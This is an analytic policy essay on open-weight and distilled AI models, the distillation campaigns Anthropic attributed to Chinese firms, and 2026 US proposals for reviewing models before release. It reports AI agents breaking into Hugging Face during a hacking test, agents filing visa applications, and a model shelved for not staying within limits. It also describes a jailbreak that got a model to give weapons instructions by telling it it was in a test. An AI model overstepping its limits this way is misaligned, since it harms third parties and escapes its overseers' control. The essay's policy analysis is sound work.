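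Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, told CBS News that safeguards on an open-weight model are "effectively meaningless". That is true for skilled users who want to remove the safeguards, but the safeguards still affect the many people who use the model unaltered. Altering a model as large as Kimi K3 takes expensive hardware, though only one person has to do it and post the altered version.

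Someone who holds the weights may not even need to change them to get dangerous output. The security company Mindgard told Kimi 2.6, an earlier Moonshot model, that it was running in a safe test environment, and the model then produced instructions for weapons and attacks. The test took a week. Mindgard informed Moonshot but had received no answer when CBS News reported the test. The output doesn't prove that the instructions work, and Mindgard sells protection against this kind of problem. But if a hosted model had the same weakness, its provider could correct it for every user, which isn't possible once others hold the weights.

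### Safeguards meant to survive fine-tuning

Some researchers are trying to make safeguards that people who have a model's weights can't easily remove. In 2024 Rishub Tamirisa and colleagues described a training method that repeatedly simulates an attack. It fine-tunes a copy of the model to restore a dangerous ability, measures how well that worked, and adjusts the original so that the next attempt is less successful. The group reported that the protection survived thousands of steps of fine-tuning.

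Later that year Xiangyu Qi and colleagues retested this method and others. They found that small changes to the attack, such as a different random order of the training examples, could sometimes defeat the protection. An attacker who has the file can keep trying new attacks in private, beyond the limited set a defender can test.

Leaving hazardous material out of the training text may work better, because an attacker would then have to teach the model the subject instead of just getting it to stop refusing. In 2025 Kyle O'Brien and colleagues, including researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, filtered documents about dangerous biology from the training data for a model with 6.9 billion parameters. The filtered model resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million word fragments of the kind of text that had been removed. Filtering did little harm to its other abilities.

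Their experiment has two limits. The model was tiny compared with Kimi K3, and a larger one might work out some of what the filter removed. The filtered model could also still use dangerous information included in a question, so filtering offers less protection when a model can search the internet.

Amodei mentions another approach, "modular" training, which Anthropic worked on with the company AE Studio. Broadly, it is meant to confine certain knowledge to a separate part of the network, which the developer can leave out of the public version. If this works at full scale, a company could publish a model's general abilities and keep the most hazardous ones on its own servers.

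### How distillation works

Distillation copies some of a model's abilities without copying its weights. Developers call the stronger model the *teacher* and the weaker one the *student*. The basic procedure has four steps:

1. The student's developer collects questions in an area it wants to improve, such as programming.

2. It sends the questions to the teacher and saves the answers. If it can also get the reasoning that the teacher wrote on the way to an answer, the student can learn the method as well as the result.

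3. It throws out poor answers, for example programs that don't run.

4. It trains the student to produce the remaining answers itself.

The last step uses the same kind of training as the one that made the student in the first place. Let *y*₁, *y*₂ and so on be the word fragments in one of the teacher's answers, and let *p*(*y*ₜ) be the probability that the student gives to fragment *t* after reading the question and the fragments before it. The training software tries to reduce

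$$\text{loss} = -\sum_{t} \ln p(y_t)$$

A fragment adds 0.69 to the total if the student gave it a probability of 50 percent, but only 0.11 if the student gave it 90 percent. The software adjusts the student's weights to make the teacher's answers more likely.

Developers can reuse an AI model's answer many times, even if it was expensive to produce. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a Reuters investigation based on more than 300 Chinese documents, describes a 2024 project at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. The researchers selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and had another OpenAI model translate them, which produced 10,750 examples in two languages for training an Alibaba model. They also warned that relying too much on distillation could leave developers waiting for others to make breakthroughs.

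Stealing a model's weights copies all its abilities, while distillation copies only those that show in its answers. Distillation also requires chips, staff and a student model good enough to learn from the answers. It therefore helps an existing AI company much more than it helps a criminal, though the criminal may benefit later if the company publishes the student's weights.

The teacher's safeguards often don't carry over to the student. If all the questions are about programming, the answers contain few examples of refusing to help with a weapon. The student's developer can add its own safeguards, but it doesn't have to.

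### Anthropic's figures and what they prove

A distiller has to query the teacher model, so the company hosting it has a chance to notice. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in China, so the companies went through resellers. One reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillers' requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax, one of the three companies, moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

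A second report in September named at least seven companies. Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) gives much larger numbers:

| Company | Exchanges in the February report | Exchanges in the September report |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | None reported | Over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
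| Z.AI | None reported | Over 3.4 million, June and July |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Named, among others |

Anthropic also reported that Moonshot had secretly forwarded nearly 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude in ten days and shown them Claude's answers as if they came from Kimi. It used 5,380 accounts for this, so each one sent

$$\frac{300{,}000}{5{,}380 \times 10} \approx 5.6$$

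requests a day on average, fewer than many ordinary customers. Alibaba's campaign was much easier to distinguish from normal use. At its peak it sent almost 3 million requests a day through a little over 3,500 accounts, or more than 800 each. In practice Anthropic also looks for coordinated timing, shared payment details and thousands of variations on the same question.

These are Anthropic's own figures about its competitors, and outsiders can't check how it traced the accounts. But Anthropic describes the methods in detail and says other companies saw the same actors on their platforms. NDTV Profit's *China Probes AI Startups DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Claude Data Routing, Breaches* relays a report that China had opened investigations into both companies over the forwarding of users' data. If accurate, the report suggests that Chinese regulators found some of Anthropic's account plausible.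 Chinese officials have rejected American accusations about distillation as an attempt to suppress the country's AI industry.

The number of exchanges doesn't show how much distilling Claude improved Kimi K3. Some of Moonshot's 23 million exchanges may have come too late to affect the model, which launched in mid-July. Kratsios said Moonshot had distilled Fable, but most of the forwarded requests went to Opus, another Claude model. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* treats the size of the benefit as the central question. An American official told Reuters that distillation was the main reason Chinese models had caught up. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, saying that better engineering, algorithms and data had also mattered.

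Anthropic announced on October 12 that new defences had cut the reasoning distillers could extract by 90 to 99 percent, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. It stopped new accounts from editing earlier parts of a conversation, a method distillers had used to extract Claude's reasoning, and it now charges for some requests it blocks. CNN Chile's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de copiar su inteligencia artificial* reports that the company banned some accounts in less than two hours.

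The defences also forced some legitimate developers to rewrite their software. Anthropic expects distillers to adapt, though it hadn't yet seen a very sophisticated and persistent attempt to get around the new measures. Distillers can also switch to another company's model, as Z.AI reportedly did when it found Fable 5 too well protected. Z.AI later released GLM-5.3, which a US government testing centre rated the most capable open-weight model at hacking so far. One company's defences may therefore do little to stop an ability from spreading when other companies sell access to models that also have it.

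### Is distillation theft?

Distillation is not illegal in itself. Anthropic calls it a widely used and legitimate method, and companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. Stanford's Alpaca, the version of LLaMA that cost a few hundred dollars to make, was distilled from an OpenAI model. The industry letter describes the technique as part of a long tradition of learning from existing technology, and Chinese officials defended it in similar terms when American officials raised the subject in July.

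OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' answers to train competitors, but a breach of these terms is a matter of contract. Copyright may not help them much because no person wrote the answers, which is also why it may not protect weights. American developers also trained their models on enormous amounts of other people's writing, often without asking, which makes it awkward for them to object when others train on their models' answers.

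The strongest complaints against Moonshot are about fake accounts, evasion of a ban on Chinese customers, and users whose requests went to a foreign company without their knowledge. A government could punish all of these without restricting distillation. *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) urges Congress to pass the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act and calls for the government to blacklist the companies involved. These measures could deter a company that needs American chips or customers, but they wouldn't remove what a student model had already learned.

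### Generic drugs, a legal way to copy

A generic drug manufacturer also saves money by relying on someone else's expensive work. Once the patents expire, American law lets it sell the drug without repeating the clinical trials.

The manufacturer must first show the FDA that its version is *bioequivalent*, meaning it delivers the drug to the body in nearly the same way. Volunteers usually take both versions, and researchers measure how much of the drug reaches the blood and how high its concentration rises. For each measure, they calculate the ratio of the generic to the original, with a 90 percent confidence interval to allow for chance differences between volunteers. The whole interval must lie between 80 and 125 percent. The generic must also normally carry the same warnings as the original.

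Nobody checks a distilled model in this way. It may match the teacher on programming questions and differ from it on everything else, so the teacher's safety tests are little evidence of how safe it is. A distilled model can also lose the teacher's safeguards altogether, whereas a generic has to carry the same warnings as the original drug.

AI companies also have no equivalent of a patent that expires. They keep their models secret and forbid competitors to train on their models' answers for as long as the terms of service last. A system closer to the one for medicines might let competitors distil a model after a fixed period, provided they tested the result and gave it comparable safeguards. A regulator would still need a test as informative for AI as a blood measurement is for a drug, and a way to make foreign companies take part.

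### What one more open model adds

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argued in 2024 that people should judge an open model by its *marginal risk*. This is the danger it adds to what attackers can already do with search engines, closed models and other open ones:

$$\text{marginal risk} = \text{risk with the release} - \text{risk without it}$$

By this test, an American ban on Kimi K3 after July 27 would have done very little to stop attackers. *Panic over Moonshot’s Kimi K3 is a sputnik moment for ‘open’ AI* (2026) points out that everyone outside the United States could still get the model. Chip controls might not have stopped them from running it either, since Alibaba and Huawei quickly adapted their own hardware to it.

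The test is harder to apply before a release. Closed models already had most of Kimi K3's abilities, but their providers used filters and could close accounts. A fair test therefore compares Kimi K3 with what an attacker could get those models to do, and with the best open model already available. By that comparison, Kimi K3 may have given hackers and fraudsters a good deal of extra help, though nobody appears to have measured how much.

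Small increases in risk can also add up. Suppose each new open model makes a certain attack 5 percent more likely to succeed than the one before. No single release looks important, but after 14 releases the chance has nearly doubled, since 1.05¹⁴ is about 1.98. A regulator could detect this increase by comparing each model with those available on a fixed date as well as with the latest competitor, although nobody can undo the earlier releases.

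Open models also help defenders. After a commercial model's safeguards blocked Hugging Face's investigation of the July break-in, the company switched to GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from Z.AI, according to The Indian Express. The open model was useful because no outside company had to approve the investigation. This is only one incident, though, and a provider could have solved the problem by giving verified investigators a less restricted hosted model. Hugging Face also depends on people sharing models, so it has an interest in showing that open models are useful.

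The industry's argument about defence is based mainly on software, where many people can look for a flaw and a company can quickly release a fix. Amodei thinks biology may be different. He worries that a capable enough model could help someone turn a virus into a pandemic weapon using widely available materials, while a defence would take years even if things went well. His example is Operation Warp Speed, the US programme to speed up COVID-19 vaccines.

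Much depends on how far a model can replace laboratory skill and on how easily an attacker can get materials. If an attacker has to order DNA from a company, the company might still screen the order. Amodei could be right about biology and the letter right about software. In that case, a developer could do more good by publishing a capable programming model and leaving dangerous biology out of its training than by publishing everything or nothing. The law firm Mishcon de Reya similarly recommends regulating abilities and risk rather than openness alone.

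The courts' reasoning about the hydrogen bomb article and the gun files also supports testing a model before its release, since a developer can make up for a delay but can't withdraw the weights once they are out. Waiting still harms users, especially those who can't afford closed models, and if nobody knows how to pass the test, the delay could become a ban.

### Who stands to gain

Nearly everyone in the dispute would profit from winning it. Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce Department official, called it a "cage fight over the future of the AI industry" and thought it was mostly about money and market power.

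The State of AI points out that Nvidia sells more chips if thousands of companies run their own models than if a handful of providers run models for them. Microsoft and Google sell cloud services on which customers can run open models. OpenAI signed the letter even though it earns most of its money from closed models and, the Times reported, had pushed for restrictions on Chinese competitors. It told the newspaper that both open and closed models had a role.

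Anthropic would benefit if its customers couldn't switch to a cheap Chinese model. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) notes that the company was heading for a stock market listing that could value it at a trillion dollars. According to Fortune (2026), David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture", meaning that it uses fear to get rules that only it can easily meet. Amodei's proposal for safety tests would exempt less capable models from start-ups and universities, which answers part of the charge. The exemption wouldn't help a competitor with a model as strong as Kimi K3, and action against distillation would protect Anthropic's business whatever its effect on safety.

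Moonshot also has commercial reasons for openness. Free weights attract developers who might hesitate to send their data to a Chinese company, and the licence lets Moonshot negotiate with large hosting businesses. Willison found that seven providers offered Kimi K3 on the day the weights came out, most at the same price as Moonshot. Competition hadn't made the model cheaper yet, but customers unhappy with one provider could switch to another.

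### The five questions for open and distilled models

1. *Can a holder copy the thing cheaply?* Anyone with enough storage can copy Kimi K3 in a few hours. Distilling Claude takes many thousands or millions of requests and a training run, and the copy is only partial.

2. *Does each use consume material?* No. A distiller does use the teacher's computers for every answer it collects, so the host can charge more or refuse. The finished student works without the teacher.

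3. *Can its movement be detected?* Nobody can reliably follow downloads of the weights. A host can sometimes recognise distillation from the pattern of requests, but much less easily when a distiller spreads them over thousands of accounts.

4. *Can it be recalled or repaired?* Moonshot can publish a safer version of Kimi K3 but can't make anyone use it. Anthropic can cut off a distiller and can't take back the answers.

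5. *Is there an identifiable party to sanction?* Moonshot and the other developers are easy to name, and the United States can threaten their access to chips and customers. Resellers with false identities are harder to find, and so is a private user who removes a model's safeguards.

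## The 2026 White House plan to review AI models like drugs

Once Moonshot published Kimi K3, the US government could punish the company or deter its customers, but it couldn't withdraw the model. This is the usual argument for checking models before release. In May 2026, two months before Kimi K3 came out, a senior White House official said the government might check models before release, much as the FDA checks drugs. The order President Trump signed four weeks later was far weaker than that proposal.

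### Earlier proposals for an FDA for AI

Researchers had been working on the idea for several years. *Safe Before Sale* (2023), a report by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, borrowed from the FDA's rules for the riskiest medical devices. It proposed requiring developers to show that a general-purpose model was safe before putting it on the market, and having auditors keep examining it afterwards. The AI Now Institute's 2024 report on the FDA also favoured putting the burden of proof on companies before a sale, though mainly for particular applications of AI.

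Cole Salvador's *Certified Safe* (2024) proposes starting review earlier. A developer would need permission before one of the largest training runs and again before deploying the model, and monitoring would continue after deployment. Salvador counts unauthorised deployment and the difficulty of specifying when a model is ready among the main obstacles, much as Carpenter and Ezell do.

### Hassett's comparison and the June order

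In April 2026 Anthropic limited the release of Claude Mythos Preview because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. According to Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models*, this alarmed officials in an administration that had tried to keep AI regulation to a minimum. On May 6 Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, described a possible executive order on Fox Business. Under the order, companies would release models that might create vulnerabilities only after the models were "proven safe, just like an FDA drug", according to Bloomberg Government's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026).

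A draft from that month gave the government up to 90 days with a model before its release. Some industry officials wanted 14 days, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Trump called off the signing, saying he worried that the order would make American companies lose their lead over China. Accounts differ on how strict the plan had been, though they may be describing different drafts. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* mentions an early draft that would have made the review compulsory, whereas Tech Policy Press reports that the May draft already ruled out mandatory licensing.

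Trump signed the final version on June 2. Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the review works as follows:

1. Federal agencies develop a classified test of how well AI models can hack.

2. The director of the NSA uses it to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer can ask about a model that it is still working on.

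3. The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days.

4. The government and the developer together choose "trusted partners" that get the model early, partly so that they can strengthen critical infrastructure.

The developer can decline to take part. The order also states that nothing in the relevant section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The order counts the 30 days back from the model's release to other trusted partners, although many news reports described them as coming before public release. Developers can release a model to partners long before they release it to the public.

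This has little in common with drug approval. Novo Nordisk had to supply the evidence for Ozempic and couldn't sell it until the FDA approved it. Under the June order, a developer can skip the review, or take part and then release the model whatever the agencies find. The FDA also published its reviewers' reasoning about Ozempic, while the AI test is secret. There is a decent case for secrecy, because a published hacking test might help attackers and a developer could train its model on the questions. But secrecy also makes the results hard for a company to dispute.

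A second article from Tech Policy Press argues that an NSA examination of a model doesn't count as a safety review, because the agency learns what the model can do and the public doesn't. The NSA long kept quiet about the flaw that EternalBlue exploited, which lends the objection some support.

Another part of the order may do more to protect against copied models. Trump told the Treasury to set up a voluntary clearinghouse with companies to find software vulnerabilities and distribute patches. A good patch protects a hospital's computers whether the attacker uses a stolen model, a foreign one or an American service.

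### Claude Fable and the voluntary review

The government soon showed that it could stop a model without a licensing law. According to *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI* (Londoño, 2026), when Anthropic expanded access to its Fable and Mythos models, the administration used export controls to bar foreign nationals from them, including those living in the United States. Anthropic said the ban was so complicated to enforce that it had to shut the models down. After private negotiations, Fable returned weeks later with stricter safeguards. OpenAI also delayed GPT-5.6, reportedly because the White House asked it to.

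Londoño calls the result "a licensing system in disguise". He works for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that opposes most regulation of this kind, but the episode supports his central point, because a review isn't very voluntary if a company expects the government to retaliate for skipping it.

The government could interrupt access to Fable because Anthropic hosted it. If Anthropic had published the weights, foreign users could have kept running their copies.

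### The unpublished framework

The agencies had 60 days to work out the details, and an official confirmed on August 3 that they had finished, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The next day the White House showed the framework to a small group of companies, but attendees couldn't scan or photograph it. The White House has said it doesn't plan to publish the document, so most of what outsiders know comes from unnamed people who were briefed.

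According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework covers only closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, and it doesn't clearly define either term. During the review, the model has to stay in a high-security environment with limited employee access and detailed logs of who uses it. Officials encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible. For a similar reason, the FDA makes drug companies show that the product they will sell is the one they tested. But if the government waits for a nearly finished model, it may learn nothing about earlier versions.

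Semafor reports that people in the industry worry the secrecy will deter companies outside the briefing from volunteering. Smaller and open-source developers fear that customers will prefer closed, "government-approved" models, according to Fortune (2026). By September 10 the White House still hadn't released the framework, and CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* notes that neither side has to disclose the results or even say whether a company took part. But OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had submitted its Astra model, and he called the process "productive".

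### From the White House accord to the new Congress

In late September six companies signed a voluntary accord with Trump on AI safety. On October 4 he set up a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* reports that the task force has 120 days, until February 1, 2027, to make recommendations and is considering mandatory incident reporting. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that on December 3 the signatories agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month and to have minimum standards for internal controls by January 31. None of these commitments lets the government block a model.

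A veto would need Congress, which Democrats will control from January. They will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Representative Lori Trahan is rewriting a bill called the FRONTIER Act to expand incident reporting and require audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. The Leadership Now Project, a business group, wants the government to be able to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models.

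Trump could veto any such law. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin points out that overriding a veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. Even if every Democrat voted in favour, about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators would have to join them. Wiblin expects it to be hard to win over that many Republicans without weakening the rules.

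### What OpenAI and Anthropic asked for

The two companies went further than the White House. In June Anthropic asked Congress to require independent safety tests and to let the government block or delay dangerous deployments. Quartz (2026) reports that the rules would apply to models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, if the developer earned over $500 million from AI or spent over $1 billion on AI research and development. The tests would cover biological weapons, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, loss of control over AI systems, and the use of AI to speed up AI development.

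OpenAI published a blueprint on June 2, the day Trump signed the order. The evaluator it proposed couldn't stop a release, which the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* identifies as the sharpest difference from Anthropic's plan. By September OpenAI was asking for more, and Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, called for mandatory national safety rules based on what models can do. The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* lists "pre-deployment evaluation gates" among the company's requests. The word "gates" suggests that a model could fail, but it's unclear from the phrase alone who could then stop the release.

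| Proposal | When the main check happens | Can the government refuse? |
|---|---|---|
| Ada Lovelace Institute, 2023 | Before sale, with audits before and after | Yes |
| *Certified Safe*, 2024 | Before large training runs and again before deployment | Yes, both times |
| June 2026 order | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | No |
| OpenAI, June 2026 | Before release | No |
| Anthropic, June 2026 | Before deployment | Yes |

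Both companies can afford the tests more easily than a smaller competitor can. But their proposals would also give the government formal power to interfere with their releases, which it had already done without that power, so the proposals are less likely to be purely self-interested.

### Which objections depend on copying

Castro argues broadly against a veto in *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety*, written for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank. He calls the FDA analogy "fundamentally misplaced" because models are information products, closer to software or publishing than to something that enters a patient's body.

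That argument combines two properties of information. First, information can be speech, and American governments usually can't require people to get approval before they speak. Courts would have to decide whether that protects a file of weights, and the answer wouldn't change if weights were difficult to copy. Second, information spreads easily because it can be copied. Castro expects foreign developers to keep publishing open-weight models online, so a licensing system would burden American companies while determined attackers got similar abilities elsewhere.

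This objection is very strong against a slow review but much weaker against a quick one, at least while open models remain months behind. If they trail by four to eight months, as the UK AI Security Institute estimated, a 30-day review would use up between an eighth and a quarter of that lead. A review as long as the FDA's ten-month target for most drugs would use up all of it, and users could download a comparable open model before the American one reached the market.

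Copying is also the best argument for a review, because nobody can recall weights after their release. Holding back one more model achieves little if a dangerous ability is already available in an open model, but otherwise the review may be the last chance to keep that ability from becoming openly available.

The remaining objections would apply to licensing almost anything:

- *Delay.* Castro notes that safety reviews of new aircraft take five to nine years, whereas developers often produce new models within months. AI's pace makes delay more expensive, but an aircraft maker has the same complaint, and nobody can download an aircraft.

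- *Politics.* A government that can hold up a product can use that power against a company it dislikes. The Defense Department had already labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, and Anthropic sued to overturn the designation. Londoño thinks the FDA has imposed extra reviews for political reasons too.

- *Protection for large companies.* Big firms can pay for lawyers and tests that a start-up can't afford. Drug companies have the same advantage.

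Londoño prefers a formal process to the White House's current one. An agency acting under a law passed by Congress would have to explain its decisions publicly and let companies appeal, whereas Anthropic had to negotiate in private. He still considers FDA-style approval a poor fit for AI, but his argument about political abuse supports clear rules more than it supports having none. Judge Fletcher objected to the encryption rules of the 1990s for similar reasons.

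### Hosted, open-weight, stolen and foreign models

A review before release can work well for a hosted model because the developer is known, holds the weights, and can fix what the reviewers find. But hosted models need this review least, since their developers can also correct or withdraw them after release. The framework covers hosted models but leaves out open-weight models, whose mistakes are permanent.

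A review can still reasonably start with closed models, because they are usually the most capable and early access gives defenders time to find and patch flaws before attackers can use the same model. Thirty days isn't long for this. Windows users had about twice as long to install Microsoft's patch before the WannaCry attack, and many still hadn't installed it.

Only a review before publication can prevent copies of an open-weight model from spreading. The testers would have to consider both how the original behaves and what a stranger could do with a few hundred dollars of fine-tuning. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that nothing in the framework should be read as restricting open models that are already out. This is a small concession, because such restrictions wouldn't remove the existing copies. Leaving open models out of the review before release is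 a much larger one, though Mitchell's *SCOOP* (2026) reports that officials told companies in August they might include them later.

Until then, a developer can avoid the review by planning to publish its weights, much as it can under American export law.

A release review can't stop thieves from using stolen weights, because they don't submit models for approval. It could also increase the risk of theft if officials receive the weights, because attackers would have one more place to break into. Testing the model on the developer's computers avoids creating an extra copy. The NSA, which decides which models are covered, lost control of its EternalBlue exploit, so the framework's secure storage and access logs are sensible.

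A law could instead make good security a condition of training the next model. Wiblin suggests something like this because he thinks it "entirely possible" that the Chinese government is stealing weights from American companies. That is conjecture, but the proposal would make sense even if no theft has succeeded yet.

The comparison with medicines is weakest for foreign models. Novo Nordisk is a Danish company, but it needed the FDA's approval because Ozempic has to pass through American customs, wholesalers and pharmacies. An American can download Kimi K3 without going through any of them. The lobbyist Joseph Hoefer told Axios that the framework "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen", Alibaba's family of open models. Developers cooperate to stay on good terms with the US government, and a Chinese company has less reason to want that.

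The United States could require a review before American cloud companies host a foreign model. That would affect most businesses, which prefer renting a model to running one themselves, but not someone who has a downloaded copy and enough chips to run it. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House adviser, thinks that exempting open models may give Chinese developers a "boost". That would happen mainly if the review became slow or unpredictable enough for American customers to notice.

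### Two problems that began before release

Carpenter and Ezell point out that a failed drug does little harm on the shelf. An unreleased AI model, however, may not stay contained. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of several models, one of them unreleased, when AI agents running on them broke into Hugging Face. METR, a research organisation that investigated the incident, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16, and four days later OpenAI determined that its own agents were probably responsible.

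A veto over release wouldn't have prevented this, because the harm happened during a test. Reviewers have to run a model to learn what it can do, so a government review could create the same danger if the government's computers weren't properly isolated. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that even after the breach, the framework contained no process for companies to publicly report real-world incidents caused by unreleased models. In a much smaller incident of the same kind, Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department during tests between May and August.

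The second case is GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI had planned to release in October. On September 28 The Wall Street Journal reported that the company was shelving the model because internal tests showed that it didn't reliably stay within the limits it was given. OpenAI reportedly kept the underlying model for further training.

OpenAI voluntarily withheld the model from release, as a regulator with a veto would have ordered, and the public got the same protection because nobody outside the company could use it. But the weights still existed, so someone could steal them and employees could run them. A regulator who could only refuse a release would also have had no say over the further training. The White House's secret test might have missed the reported problem too, because the order calls for a test of how well a model can hack, and a model that is only mediocre at hacking can still ignore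 its instructions.

### Approval before training or internal use

For these reasons, some proposals would have the regulator step in earlier. *Certified Safe* would require permission before a large training run. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes published hazard levels for models, with stricter safeguards at each higher level, and independent examiners who work inside the developer, whom it compares to the Pentagon staff stationed in weapons factories. Two of the four dangers in Anthropic's plan, loss of control and AI-accelerated AI development, could also arise before anyone outside the developer has access to the model. The plan's main power is to block deployment, which could come too late to prevent them.

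The great advantage of requiring approval before training is that there are no model weights to steal yet. A large training run also needs a data centre, which gives the regulator a physical place to enforce its decision. But because the regulator could not test the model itself, it would have to judge the developer's security, its plans for containing the model, and the behaviour of earlier or smaller models. Some of its guesses would be wrong, and it would hold up runs that would have produced useful and harmless models.

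Delay would cost more at this stage. When a model is waiting for release, its developer can work on the next one. If a training run is waiting, the chips may have nothing to do. Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips that cost $2 an hour each whether it uses them or not. A 30-day wait would cost

$$100{,}000 \times \$2 \times 24 \times 30 = \$144 \text{ million}$$

This is close to the worst case, because the developer could apply in advance or use the chips for other work. But if a developer did four large runs a year, and each depended on the results of the last, 30-day reviews would add up to 120 days. A regulator could reduce the delay by approving a developer's security and procedures once a year and reviewing individual runs only if they were unusually large or different.

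A rule about internal use would apply later, once the model exists and somebody can test it. It could stop a developer from using a new model on its own software or research before anyone had checked it. But the rule would need an exception for testing, and the Hugging Face breach happened during a test. The FDA's review of plans for clinical trials may be a better guide than its approval of finished drugs. Before allowing the riskiest tests, an AI regulator could similarly ask how the developer will isolate the model, without having to decide whether the model is safe to sell.

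Examiners would then need access to a company's most valuable secrets, and each additional person with access could leak them. The government would also need many more specialists than it does for an occasional 30-day review. A developer in another country could still train a model without US approval, unless its government agreed to similar rules or the developer depended on American chips.

### The five questions for a review before release

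1. *Can a holder copy the thing cheaply?* Yes, which is why the review has to come before publication. A theft during development can still put copies in other hands before the reviewers have finished.

2. *Does each use consume material?* No. The developer can go on using a model that fails the review unless a separate rule covers internal use.

3. *Can its movement be detected?* Logs can show who has used a model during the review. They don't cover foreign models or earlier versions that the developer never submitted.

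4. *Can it be recalled or repaired?* A developer can fix a model that it hasn't yet released, and Anthropic could withdraw Fable even afterwards. If the reviewers approve an open-weight model by mistake, they can't correct the copies.

5. *Is there an identifiable party to sanction?* The large American developers are easy to identify. The June order contains no penalty for ignoring the review, although the Fable episode gives them a reason to expect one.
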